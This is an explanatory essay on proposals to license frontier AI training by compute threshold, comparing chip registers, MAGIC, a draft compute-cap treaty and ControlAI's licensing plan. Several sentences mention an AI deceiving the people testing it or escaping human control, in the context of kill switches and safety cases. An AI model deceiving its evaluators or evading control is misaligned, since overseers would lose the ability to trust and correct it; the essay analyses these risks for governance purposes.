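# International licensing of frontier AI training by compute threshold, with chip registration as a backstop

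## How compute thresholds, training licences and chip registers work

International licensing of frontier AI training would have states jointly control the most capable general-purpose models of the day by controlling the computation used to train them. Under the proposals, states would agree that nobody may train a model with more than a set amount of computation without permission from a public authority. Most proposals would also keep a register of the specialised chips used for training, so that others can notice a large unlicensed run. At the international level these are still only proposals, although European Union law already attaches duties to a compute threshold.

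Suppose a company plans a new model and calculates that training it will take more computation than the agreed threshold. The company applies for a licence, and the authority reviews its plans and grants the licence, refuses it, or grants it with conditions. If the company rents its chips, as most AI developers do, the data centre owner asks to see the licence before giving access. If the company never applies, the register still shows ten thousand chips under its name or the data centre owner's, and an inspector can ask what those chips were used for last month.

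The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by independent scientists who advise the United Nations, describes a version of this scheme. The developer notifies its government or an international body before training, and the compute provider checks the notice before granting access. The scientists think this reporting scheme could grow into a licensing system. They call it technically feasible but do not address the politics.

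### Measuring a training run

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, a very large set of numbers, through repeated arithmetic on data. This arithmetic is counted in FLOP, each a single operation on decimal numbers, and the total over the whole run is the training compute. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or data centre. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference between the two with Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. Running at full speed for a week, one A100 completes about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

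No chip runs flat out in practice, so the usual formula has four terms:

**training compute = number of chips × top speed × utilisation × seconds**

Top speed comes from the manufacturer's data sheet. For the H100, a later Nvidia chip than the A100, it is close to 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. Utilisation is the share of that speed that a real run achieves. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) put it between 20% and 60% for language models in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Chips fall short of their top speed because they spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another.

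Take 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation. Together they perform 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 FLOP each second. Dividing 10^25 FLOP by that speed gives 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. At 20% utilisation the same run takes 58 days, and at 60% it takes 19. The number of chips matters far more:

| H100s at 40% utilisation | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 289 days | 7.9 years |
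| 10,000 | 29 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days |

Erben and colleagues date the first installation of 100,000 H100s, xAI's cluster in Memphis, to July 2024.

Estimating what training run a given number of chips could complete requires assuming a number format, because halving the precision of the arithmetic typically doubles a chip's speed. The 10,000 H100s above, for example, would need only about two weeks in 8-bit format at the same utilisation.

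Training compute can also be estimated from the model instead of the machines. It is roughly six times the number of active parameters times the number of units of training data. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, this shortcut gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and a detailed count gives 4.06 × 10^25. According to Erben and colleagues, the machine-based and model-based estimates usually agree within a factor of two, so each can be used to check the other. Erben and colleagues prefer the machine-based estimate for regulation because it doesn't require developers to reveal their model's design or the size of its training data.

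Experts disagree over which computation should count toward a threshold. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run, called pre-training, because developers repeat the later fine-tuning many times and it has usually used little compute by comparison. Erben and colleagues would count all computation that directly changes the parameters of the finished model, but leave out abandoned experiments. The later stages are growing. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training. If a treaty set a threshold without a counting rule, developers would have some room to stay under it by leaving computation out of their totals.

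### Why regulators chose compute

The standard case for regulating AI through computing power comes from two 2024 papers, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues) and a later one by Heim and Koessler. AI development needs data, algorithms and computing power. Data and algorithms are information, so anyone can copy them at almost no cost once somebody publishes or steals them. Chips are physical objects, so two users cannot have the same computing power at once, and whoever holds a chip can shut others out, by unplugging it if necessary. Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling.

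Few companies are involved in making advanced AI chips. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for designing data-centre AI processors at over 90%. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures most of the advanced ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of enforcement measures, three firms produce all the high-bandwidth memory these chips need. An authority that wanted to track every new AI chip could therefore start with the records of a handful of companies.

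Heim and Koessler's paper gives reasons why the compute used in a single training run is a good trigger for regulation. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and has to because of the money at stake. Compute also tracks cost. Heim and Koessler put the chip time for a 10^25 FLOP run at about $7 million and for a 10^26 FLOP run at about $70 million, so a high threshold would not affect universities and small firms. Compute roughly tracks ability too. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between training compute and how well a model predicts its data, so a developer that cuts compute to stay under a threshold but keeps the same methods ends up with a weaker model.

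Training compute is only a rough proxy for danger. Compute correlates with prediction error, error with ability, and ability with danger, but Heim and Koessler concede that each link is loose. Post-training can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would, and better algorithms lower the compute needed for a given ability each year. Erben and colleagues, writing a year later, find that the link between pre-training compute and ability has already weakened, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning after training, when people use them. They still rate compute the best measure available before deployment. That seems right, but it only ranks compute above the alternatives they have in mind, such as tests of ability, and most of those need a finished model.

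An essay by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes regulating the company instead of the model. The trigger might be a developer's yearly spending on AI research or on computing. This avoids disputes over what counts as part of a training run, and it would cover a company that advances through many smaller runs. It fits a training licence less well, because someone must still decide which runs need permission. Between countries, it would also mean trusting a rival's accounts, which are harder to observe from outside than a data centre.

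### What crossing a threshold can trigger

The effect of a compute threshold depends on the duty that a law or treaty attaches to it. The lightest duty is reporting, where the developer must inform an authority but can proceed without approval. An American executive order of 2023, which the next administration revoked in January 2025, required this for runs above 10^26 operations. In an audit, outsiders examine the developer's precautions or test the model, and their findings may lead to new demands. A licence requires the developer to get approval before training starts. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a campaign group's brief for legislators, sets the threshold for a training licence at 10^25 FLOP and asks applicants for detailed plans to reduce risk, including procedures for shutting down a system that proves too dangerous. A ban prohibits training above the threshold,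 with no option to apply for a licence.

Many proposals combine these duties. Koopmanschap and Barten distinguish "strict" thresholds, above which an activity is forbidden, from "regulated" ones, above which it needs a licence or monitoring. Four of the eight documents they compare give figures. Their strict limits for a whole training run range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a factor of a thousand, and three of the four also set a regulated band below the strict limit.

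Compute is a crude measure, so Heim and Koessler argue that stricter duties call for higher thresholds and that compute should serve only as an "initial filter". The filter identifies models that deserve a closer look, and tests of each model then determine which safeguards it needs. Reporting and audits fit this principle easily. A licence can also fit if the threshold only determines who must apply and the authority judges each case on its merits. A flat ban does not fit, because it depends on compute alone.

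*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a draft treaty that bans training above fixed compute limits. It notes that numerical caps are common in international agreements because they avoid disputes over vaguer wording, and argues that a cap lowers the risk of accidentally crossing an unforeseen level of ability. The choice between such a ban and using a threshold to select models for testing depends on whether the tests can be trusted. If examiners can reliably tell a dangerous model from a safe one, a ban by size forbids many harmless runs unnecessarily. If they cannot, or if the danger arises during training itself, testing is not a dependable safeguard.

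Licences also raise a timing problem that reports do not. According to Erben and colleagues, three to twelve months before a run a developer has only an approximate model size and a maximum chip budget, with very high uncertainty. Small-scale trials give reliable estimates two to six weeks before the start, and the configuration becomes firm only in the last few days or two weeks. They recommend notifying the EU at that last stage. A developer can send a notice a week before training, but a licensing authority would have to decide very fast or ask for applications earlier, based on rougher figures, and let developers correct them.

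### Registers, use limits and stock caps

All of these duties depend on knowing how much compute a training run used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews the rules of the EU, the United States and Britain and finds that all three rely on developers to report this figure, with no independent technical means of checking that it is right or that developers have disclosed every run.

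A chip register is meant to narrow that gap. In Sastry and colleagues' outline, chip makers, sellers and resellers report every transfer to a common ledger, which auditors use to find missing chips and establish who is liable. Each chip might carry a physical identifier from the factory, though nobody has settled how to add one cheaply without damaging the chip. Even without a register, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, according to a count cited by Koopmanschap and Barten. A full ledger would also be a target for spies, and Sastry and colleagues want to leave small consumers out of it.

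The register provides two terms of the formula, the number of chips and their top speed, from a source other than the developer. Assuming full utilisation for the whole period, these give the most compute the holder could have used for training. If that maximum is below the threshold, the holder needed no licence. If it is above, a breach was possible but not proven, and someone must find out what the chips did, for example from a cloud company's billing data or by inspection. The register is a backstop in the sense that it helps to check compliance with a rule about training but does not itself prohibit anything.

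Even for this limited purpose, a chip register must cover fairly small holdings. Erben and colleagues report that training runs are unlikely to last longer than a year. At 40% utilisation, about 800 H100s would reach 10^25 FLOP in that time. A developer could also split a run among several data centres, none of which would look suspicious alone. ControlAI would require a separate licence, with hardware tracking, for data centres above 10^17 FLOP/s, the speed of only 100 H100s. This leaves a wide margin, because 100 H100s alone would need almost eight years to reach 10^25 FLOP.

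A use limit restricts what chips may do, however many a party holds. The training threshold is a use limit that inspectors and courts would enforce. Engineers might build other use limits into the hardware. Sastry and colleagues discuss chips that can exchange data at full speed only with a fixed group of other chips, so that nobody could join them into a cluster big enough for frontier training. They describe such mechanisms as speculative and unproven.

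A stock cap limits how many chips, or how much total computing speed, a party may hold. The closest measure in their paper is a quota on how many AI chips the world may produce each year. They expect a quota to raise prices and discourage investment in factories, and note that it would not let governments choose who gets the chips. A stock cap would at least bind particular parties, but it would require them to give up computing power they could put to permitted uses, a much larger sacrifice than registering what they own.

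Seven of the eight documents in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison include a register of where chips are, and only two would cap chip production. Under a register and a use limit alone, a state could declare a million H100s, run only models that were already trained, and comply fully. If it then left the agreement and managed to link those chips and keep them at 40% utilisation, a training run would pass 10^27 FLOP, the highest threshold among the proposed bans, in 29 days.

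## MAGIC and the global compute cap: one permitted developer

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, October 2023) proposes that a single international laboratory develop advanced AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks.) A moratorium would stop everyone else from training models above a compute threshold, so the laboratory would in effect hold the only licence to do so.

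Some proposals at the time relied on testing models after training, which Hausenloy and colleagues think is too late because a system may gain abilities quickly during training. They point out that governments regulate biological weapons without waiting for someone to build one. To step in earlier, overseers would have to watch each run constantly and be able to abort it, and the paper argues that this requires putting all the work in one facility.

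### Four features of the laboratory

Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC to be exclusive, focused on safety, highly secure and collectively supported, and they list drawbacks under each heading.

At first, member states would enforce exclusivity by requiring cloud companies to block any training run above the threshold, which the paper suggests setting at 10^24 FLOP. Cloud companies already track the size of their customers' runs, so the paper predicts that members would need no new domestic monitoring. This works for rented chips, but a government or company with its own data centre has no outside provider to block its runs. For the longer term, the paper adds a "chip directory" and export controls against states that stay out or break the rules. It sets no cap on members' chip stocks. The paper acknowledges that better algorithms will weaken the link between compute and ability, and it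 proposes lowering the threshold over time.

MAGIC would begin with models about as capable as the largest of 2023, such as GPT-4, and try to rebuild them in forms that people can understand and limit. It would move on, slowly, to more capable models only once it had a "provably safe" equivalent. If the proof failed, MAGIC would stop and wait for a breakthrough. The proposal acknowledges that there is little empirical evidence for safer designs of this kind. It also warns that a method for getting the same ability from a smaller model would make the largest models stronger if it leaked, so MAGIC would vet its research before sharing it, even with member states.

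The security measures resemble those of a nuclear weapons programme. The facility would have no internet connection, and staff would undergo background checks, work in separate compartments and could be imprisoned for disclosing secrets. The authors suggest a neutral host country such as Singapore. They concede that several independent groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one secretive institution. As an alternative, they offer a network of fewer than ten laboratories, which would be harder to secure.

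Any state could join and share the benefits, starting with scientific results from specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. But a more international staff is harder to vet, so the proposal is for many countries to join the moratorium and few to take part in the most advanced research. Most members would therefore give up advanced training in exchange for a share of the results from a laboratory they had no access to.

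Hausenloy and colleagues say they leave aside political feasibility and the laws needed to enforce the ban. They imagine the United States and a few other countries first adopting national moratoria, which a treaty would later link. They propose no voting rules, so it is unclear who would decide that a model was safe enough to continue.

### The global compute cap

Miotti filled in some of the missing detail in two companion papers. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) is the current revision of a policy paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is a draft treaty of fourteen articles. Both divide training runs into three tiers, and the treaty puts a number on each boundary:

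- Below the **Danger Threshold** of 10^21 FLOP, the treaty requires nothing, though states may make rules of their own.
- Between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, anyone who develops or uses a system must show that they follow suitable safeguards, such as information security, risk assessments and outside audits.
- Above the **Moratorium Threshold** of 10^24 FLOP, states must prohibit civilian and military systems alike.

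A separate clause bans AGI and anything more capable, however little compute it takes.

These thresholds are low. At 40% utilisation, 1,000 H100s reach 10^24 FLOP in 29 days, and a single H100 reaches 10^21 in the same time. Heim and Koessler's estimate of $7 million in chip time for 10^25 FLOP scales down to about $700,000 for the ban and $700 for the start of regulation. Their argument that a compute threshold would spare universities does not apply to the lower threshold, which a student could cross.

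In 2023 the upper number was closer to the frontier, and Miotti describes it as roughly the size of ChatGPT. The draft treaty bans possession and use as well as development, with no exception for existing models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone can download, took about 40 times the permitted compute to train. A government that ratified the treaty today would have to remove such models from use, a far larger task than stopping new training runs. The treaty also defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, but developers now do most training at 16 bits or fewer, and the treaty gives no rule for converting between the two.

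States would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds, which Miotti expects to fall as algorithms improve. They would report the amount and location of "large concentrations" of advanced chips, a term the draft does not define, and accept checks for undeclared clusters. They would also promise to negotiate the creation of an international agency, which could adjust both thresholds and could lift the moratorium if it had compelling evidence that it could build AGI safely. The treaty would take effect 60 days after a second state ratified it, and a state could withdraw with six months' notice.

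Miotti's policy paper exempts its laboratory, MAGIC, from the ban, but the draft treaty has no such clause. The treaty requires its agency to research highly powerful AI systems, yet nothing in the text allows the agency to train one above 10^24 FLOP before it lifts the moratorium.

They also differ on the middle tier. The treaty calls for developers to follow safeguards, while the policy paper calls for "affirmative evidence" that the risk of extinction is acceptably low. A developer might have to show, for example, that bypassing its model's protections would cost more than $100,000, or that the model cannot deceive people on its own initiative. Miotti adds that experts do not yet know how to show this kind of safety. If regulators applied the standard strictly, they would have to refuse every application, so the ban would in practice begin at the Danger Threshold.

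Miotti hoped that one leading country would adopt a national cap at once and that most major AI powers would sign the treaty within a year of the summit. That year ended in November 2024 without a treaty.

### Laboratories with a ceiling

Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, also from 2023, influenced Miotti's draft. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) review such proposals in *International Agreements on AI Safety* and report that Bilge would reserve training above 10^23 FLOP for a Joint AI Safety Laboratory and forbid it to everyone above 2.5 × 10^25. The laboratory could use up to 250 times as much compute as a private developer, but its ceiling is more than a third below the compute that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Miotti and Bilge later worked together on *A Narrow Path*, which includes a similar laboratory called GUARD. The treaty that Scholefield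 and colleagues recommend relies instead on audits and a power to pause.

The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, published a version without compute figures. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) sorts systems by their risk of global catastrophe. Systems of negligible risk need no common rules. Those of "manageable" risk need a licence, which national authorities could issue under global standards. Systems of "tolerable" risk are restricted to an international joint laboratory, and nobody may build those of "unacceptable" risk until better safety methods exist.

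| Proposal | Limit for private developers | Limit for an international laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Hausenloy and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | No fixed limit; must stop if safety is unproven |
| Miotti, policy paper | 10^24 FLOP | No fixed limit; needs evidence of safety |
| Miotti, draft treaty | 10^24 FLOP | The same, until the agency lifts the ban |
| Bilge's treaty | 10^23 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
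| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | "Manageable" risk | "Tolerable" risk |

Sorting by risk addresses what governments care about, but it requires measuring the risk before the system exists. Cass-Beggs and colleagues acknowledge that the methods for doing this are at an early stage. They propose that regulators use the most cautious of the reasonable estimates where scientists disagree, and a scientific commission could still use training compute as one indicator. They cite nuclear power as a model for the political choice of how much risk to accept. Nuclear regulators typically require the chance of severe core damage to stay below one in 10,000 per year. Engineers can support such a figure with decades of operating data, but there is no comparable data for an AI model that has not been built.

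### Should the laboratory be exempt?

The case for a compute cap rests on the premise that nobody knows how to build AGI safely. If so, an international laboratory does not know either, and a system that escapes human control is equally dangerous whoever trained it. Exempting MAGIC from the cap also makes the threshold hard to set. If runs just above it are harmless, governments will want to do them for their own projects and will resent the monopoly, but if those runs might be catastrophic, MAGIC should not do them either. A ban without exceptions is also easier to defend in public than one that lets an official body build something that could kill everyone.

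MAGIC's security partly addresses this. Some dangers depend on who holds a model, because criminals or rival states can steal it from a poorly protected company and misuse it. Some models may well be too dangerous for a company to hold but acceptable in a sealed facility. Security helps much less against a model that deceives the people testing it. Hausenloy and colleagues also argue that dangerous abilities can appear during training, and if so, this can happen during MAGIC's own training runs.

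The other part of the reply is that MAGIC could go slowly, since it would have no competitor. In an essay on restraining AI development, Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, gives an example of why competition matters. Suppose a country thinks the risk of extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. The country has reason to race if its rival is racing, but if the rival holds back, racing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, so holding back can be better for both. The numbers are illustrative, but in a case like this an agreement could hold without either side acting against its own interest, provided that each believes the other will keep to it and both take the risk seriously.

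This is an argument for the moratorium, though, which would end the race even without a laboratory. Carlsmith gives two reasons for also having the laboratory. First, safety research needs real AI systems to work on, and he sees this research as the main use of any time gained by a pause. Second, he thinks governments are less likely to accept restrictions with no plan for approving further development. He expects a decades-long ban to be hard to maintain anyway, as algorithms improve and governments change. The first reason will not persuade people who expect safety research on current kinds of AI to fail or to produce dangerous advances by accident.

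MAGIC's pace would depend on how much proof of safety it required. Carlsmith warns against demanding formal proof, because delay is also harmful. He assumes that about 0.75% of people die each year and that the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI is 0.1%. He calculates that, even if safe superintelligence eliminated both risks, delaying it another year would be worthwhile if that cut the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. He thinks each extra year of delay could easily achieve this for some years, but perhaps not for decades. Provable safety might take much longer than that, and if MAGIC settled for less, it would be deciding for everyone how much risk to take.

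Cass-Beggs and colleagues handle this better than the MAGIC papers do. Their proposed laboratory could train a system above the licensing limit only if a separate agency recommended it, a political council authorised it, and the expected benefits justified it. If AI advanced quickly but control methods did not, they expect that even the laboratory would refrain from training the most powerful models it could. Bilge's fixed ceiling is cruder, but the laboratory's staff would have no discretion to exceed it.

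A treaty could also postpone the laboratory. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, mentions a globally monitored project among the possible conditions for lifting its restrictions, along with a years-long record of success in solving alignment problems. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that a joint project reduces risk only indirectly, by freeing resources for research on preparedness. Starting with the ban seems sounder, because states could stop the most dangerous runs without first agreeing on how to govern a laboratory, and could decide on the exemption later, when they knew more about the risks. The objection is strong against the open-ended exemption in *Taking control*, but weaker against a laboratory that must get outside permission for each larger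 run.

### Who would control a single developer

Even if MAGIC could work safely, it would be extraordinarily powerful. Under Miotti's policy paper, it would build the strongest models, set the thresholds for everyone else, certify the regulators who supervise the middle tier, and maintain a "kill switch" for shutting down other developers' systems. It would therefore decide how much competition it faced. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* warns that a successful joint project could become powerful compared with any single signatory state.

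Carlsmith calls the concentration of power his most salient concern about restraining AI, and explains why international schemes tend towards it. Within a country, the regulator need not be a developer. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any, and several manufacturers compete under its rules. An international regulator would have to examine an American company's most valuable secrets to judge whether its next model was safe. If some of the inspectors were Chinese, Washington would assume the secrets would reach Beijing, and Beijing would have the same fear about American inspectors. The countries could pool their secrets, which means the leader gives up its lead, or they could approve no further development. Pooling leads naturally to a single project, in which the regulator and the developer are hard to separate.

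He does not conclude that restraint is a mistake. Unrestrained development could also leave one company or government dominant, and a slower pace would give societies time to build checks. He suggests spreading oversight over several independent bodies, requiring transparency and adding expiry dates to keep the new institutions from becoming entrenched. The council, agency and court in the CIGI plan provide some of this, but they do not solve the problem of secrets.

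*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a working note from the research organisation Forethought, gives a more detailed answer and tentatively favours an international project over the alternatives. Compared with an American government project, an international one would make it harder for one country to use AI to establish a dictatorship. Compared with private companies under regulation, it would be more likely to achieve a monopoly and so reduce racing, but it would also concentrate power and might innovate less. Compared with a project led by the United Nations, it would be more feasible but less likely to include China, and leaving China out could itself lead to a race.

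The design copies Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation that once ran communications satellites. The United States would hold 52% of the votes and eight other founding members 15% between them. Most decisions would need a simple majority. Choosing the AI's goals, deploying it and releasing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. Half the computing power would be outside the United States. All the founders would have access to kill switches, and each would hold one part of the encrypted weights.

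Under these rules, the United States could settle ordinary matters alone, but on major ones it would need almost 15 more percentage points of the vote, which the other founders would have just enough votes to supply. All the other voters together would have at most 48%, so they could block a major decision but not pass one without the United States. The physical safeguards would therefore matter more than the votes if the United States tried to take over the project. Forethought proposes splitting the weights only if that proves technically feasible.

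The project also has a different purpose from MAGIC. Members would need its approval for runs above 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MAGIC's limit, and would have to accept checks to confirm that their models could not substantially automate AI research. The project itself would fund runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Forethought accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, in exchange for a lead that would let the project slow down at the most dangerous moments. This works only if the project does slow down once it is ahead, when a majority shareholder might have strong reasons to continue.

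A consortium is also possible without a worldwide ban. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose a partnership of "bridge powers", mid-sized economies that have AI talent and computing power but cannot reach the frontier alone. They estimate that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing power and China 15%. Other countries must either depend on American or Chinese models, whose owners could cut off access, or use less AI and fall behind. They project that by 2028 a single leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and its cluster $20.6 billion, sums that partners could share.

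Such a partnership would spread power more widely than MAGIC, but it would enter the race that MAGIC was meant to end. Abecassis and colleagues count on five European "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. If those chips matched H100s, one gigafactory at 40% utilisation would pass 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours, so no country could both carry out the blueprint and comply with Miotti's draft treaty.

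## A Narrow Path: separate licences for training, data centres and applications

ControlAI, the campaign group that Andrea Miotti founded, published *A Narrow Path* in October 2024. The plan's goal is to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI vastly more capable than humans, for at least 20 years. The treaty that Miotti drafted a year earlier would have banned every training run above 10^24 FLOP. The new plan would let companies train large models with a licence from a national regulator, but it would forbid certain abilities in models of any size.

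In *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, a Future of Life Institute podcast interview about the plan, Miotti says the 20-year figure is partly meant to discipline the people writing the policy, who can check whether the measures would really hold for that long. He also thinks governments may need most of that time to build new institutions and a science of AI. By the plan's estimate, superintelligence could arrive within three to 15 years, so the measures would have to keep working long after companies could otherwise have built it.

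The plan has three phases. In Phase 0 (Safety), countries immediately pass laws and set up regulators to prevent the development of AI that nobody can control. In Phase 1 (Stability), they create international institutions so that rivalry between states does not undo those laws. Phase 2 (Flourishing) is for learning how to build "transformative" AI, which could do much of the world's work and research while staying under human control.

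### The international bodies of Phase 1

An International AI Safety Commission, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would monitor stocks of computing power and check that each member ran a proper licensing system. National governments would still issue the licences. Members could also inspect one another, so a government that distrusted the commission could gather its own evidence.

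Phase 1 also includes a joint laboratory called GUARD, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development. Like MAGIC, GUARD could do research too risky for companies, under security similar to a military programme's. Member states would share whatever GUARD could prove safe.

The interviewer asked why a country like Nigeria would join if it might grow faster outside the agreement. Miotti answered that members would share GUARD's results. The interviewer then pointed out that many advances in AI also have harmful uses, so GUARD might have good reason to withhold them. Miotti agreed. Even a fully controllable system for biology could help someone design a new pathogen, so GUARD might release some results only to member governments. As a member, Nigeria would still receive some results, chosen by GUARD.

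GUARD also has a timing problem. Miotti says nobody can yet predict a model's abilities from the computing power and data used to train it, and compares the field to the study of heat before anyone could measure temperature. He wants a science of intelligence that would show where superintelligence begins, so that developers could stop well short of it. The plan leaves this science to Phase 2, but GUARD starts in Phase 1. Unless the science comes early, GUARD would be training advanced models without knowing how close they were to superintelligence.

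### Applying for a licence

The figures for the licences come from ControlAI's 2025 briefing for legislators. Suppose a company wants to train a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP on 20,000 rented H100s, which would take about 72 days at 40% utilisation, and another firm then wants to adapt the model for hospitals. The developer, the owner of the chips and the firm adapting the model would each need a different licence.

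The developer needs a training licence because its run exceeds 10^25 FLOP. It must submit plans for reducing risk that match the voluntary commitments AI companies made at the Seoul summit in 2024, including a procedure for shutting the model down. The briefing sets no deadline for the regulator's decision and no standard of proof. Both matter because developers settle the final details of a run only days or weeks before it starts.

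Cloud providers and data centres above 10^17 FLOP/s need a compute licence for the chips they own. To keep it, they must track their hardware and, as banks do, check who their customers are. These checks connect the two licences, since an owner who knows who is renting 20,000 chips can ask to see that customer's training licence.

Hardware tracking makes the compute licence a form of chip registration. The regulator would learn which sites hold more than about 100 H100s, and the owners would have to account for those chips. But the briefing does not specify what owners must record or whether foreign inspectors could see the records. A register that only one government can read would help with domestic enforcement, but it would give other governments little reason to trust that country.

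The hospital supplier needs an application licence. In the American version of its briefing, ControlAI proposes that applicants declare their product's purpose and sector. Approval would be automatic if the product closely resembled one already licensed and the changes did not make the model much more capable. The supplier would still need any approval medical regulators require. This licence covers a gap in the training licence, because post-training can make a model considerably more capable with little extra compute. It would be hard to enforce for models that anyone can download and modify on their own machines.

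ControlAI proposes that national AI safety institutes become independent regulators and grant the licences. In the United States, the institute would leave the Commerce Department and answer to a panel of commissioners whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, with seats split almost evenly between the parties. Fees from the companies could fund the regulator, as they partly fund American drug regulation. But an AI regulator would depend on a handful of very large companies for its fees, far fewer than pay for drug regulation.

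A board of experts within the regulator would set the thresholds, so 10^25 FLOP is only a starting point. The board could also order a developer to shut down a model or application. If a developer built a model with one of the forbidden abilities, the regulator could withdraw its licences, delete its systems and seek criminal charges. The 2024 plan has harsher penalties, which would let regulators have whole teams fired and, in extreme cases, dissolve a company and auction its assets.

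*A Narrow Path* (2024) makes the compute provider or the developer responsible for carrying out a shutdown. A commenter observed that shutting down is expensive for both, so they might hesitate in an emergency. The commenter would instead give the regulator a shutdown switch and let companies sue for damages if it used the switch without good reason. This seems better for a real emergency, provided the switch is secure.

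### How the two thresholds fit together

The training licence depends on a total amount of computation, and the compute licence on a speed. Dividing one by the other gives the time that a site just below the compute limit would need to reach the training threshold:

**10^25 FLOP ÷ 10^17 FLOP/s = 10^8 seconds, or 3.2 years**

That assumes the chips run at full speed. At 40% utilisation the run would take almost eight years, far longer than any real one, so no single unlicensed site could realistically complete a run that needs a training licence.

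Several unlicensed sites could do it together. The last column of this table uses a much lower utilisation, as an illustration, because chips in different buildings have to exchange data over slower connections:

| Unlicensed sites | H100s in total | Time to 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation | Time at 10% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 7.9 years | 32 years |
| 8 | 800 | 1 year | 4 years |
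| 20 | 2,000 | 145 days | 1.6 years |
| 100 | 10,000 | 29 days | 116 days |

The developer would still be breaking the law, because the combined run needs a training licence wherever the chips are. But no site would appear in the register, and no owner would have a duty to check its customer. How easily a developer could do this depends on how lawyers read the briefing. Its compute licence covers "cloud service providers and data centres", so a cloud company might have to add up the chips at all its sites, while a developer that owned 20 small sites might not. Counting all the chips under common ownership would close most of this gap, though separate owners could still cooperate.

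Asked about training runs spread across many data centres, Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that this is inefficient and that a strong monitoring system backed by sanctions could deal with it. In the example they discussed, a million chips were split across 100 data centres. Each site would have 10,000 chips and need a compute licence, so the register would cover them all. Sites too small to need a licence are mainly useful for runs just above the threshold. At 40% utilisation, finishing a 10^26 FLOP run within a year would take about 80 unlicensed sites. A 10^27 FLOP run would take nearly 800, which would be hard to keep secret.

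The briefing also does not give a number format for its speed limit. The figure of 100 H100s assumes 16-bit arithmetic, but with 8-bit arithmetic about 50 would reach the limit.

In the same interview, Miotti says the 2024 plan would cap the total computing power of each data centre, a limit missing from the 2025 briefing. The cap would be set fairly high, so that inspectors could calculate in advance how long a breakout would take. Suppose the cap were 40,000 H100s. A government that abandoned the agreement and used one full site at 40% utilisation would need about two years to train a model with 10^27 FLOP. To go faster, it would have to bring in more chips, which others might notice.

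This is a stock cap on each data centre, so a country could have as many of them as it liked. If it could link ten without losing efficiency, the two years would shrink to 73 days. The 2025 briefing has no cap, so the owner of a licensed data centre could keep adding chips. As a chip register, the compute licence is therefore stricter on small holdings than most proposals, but it doesn't limit large ones.

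### Four abilities forbidden at any size

The briefing would also prohibit four kinds of system, even when they are too small to need a training licence. The first is AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks. Under the 2024 plan, regulators would test for this by comparing models with people who do paid work remotely, and would treat a model that did better as if it had crossed the compute threshold. Regulators could use the test to identify a small model that had become very capable through better algorithms, but only after it had been trained, so a licensing authority could not use the test to decide whether a training run should start.

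The second prohibition is on "unbounded" AI, meaning systems without a convincing argument, known as a safety case, that they will not use dangerous abilities. Miotti compares this to building a bridge, where engineers work out the maximum load before construction. Narrow systems pass easily. A program that can only predict the shapes of proteins will not start hacking computers. For a general model, a developer might show that the training data contained no chemistry and that the model had not worked any out for itself. Proving the second part would be difficult. (The American version accidentally forbids systems "unless a robust safety case cannot be made", which is the opposite of what ControlAI means.)

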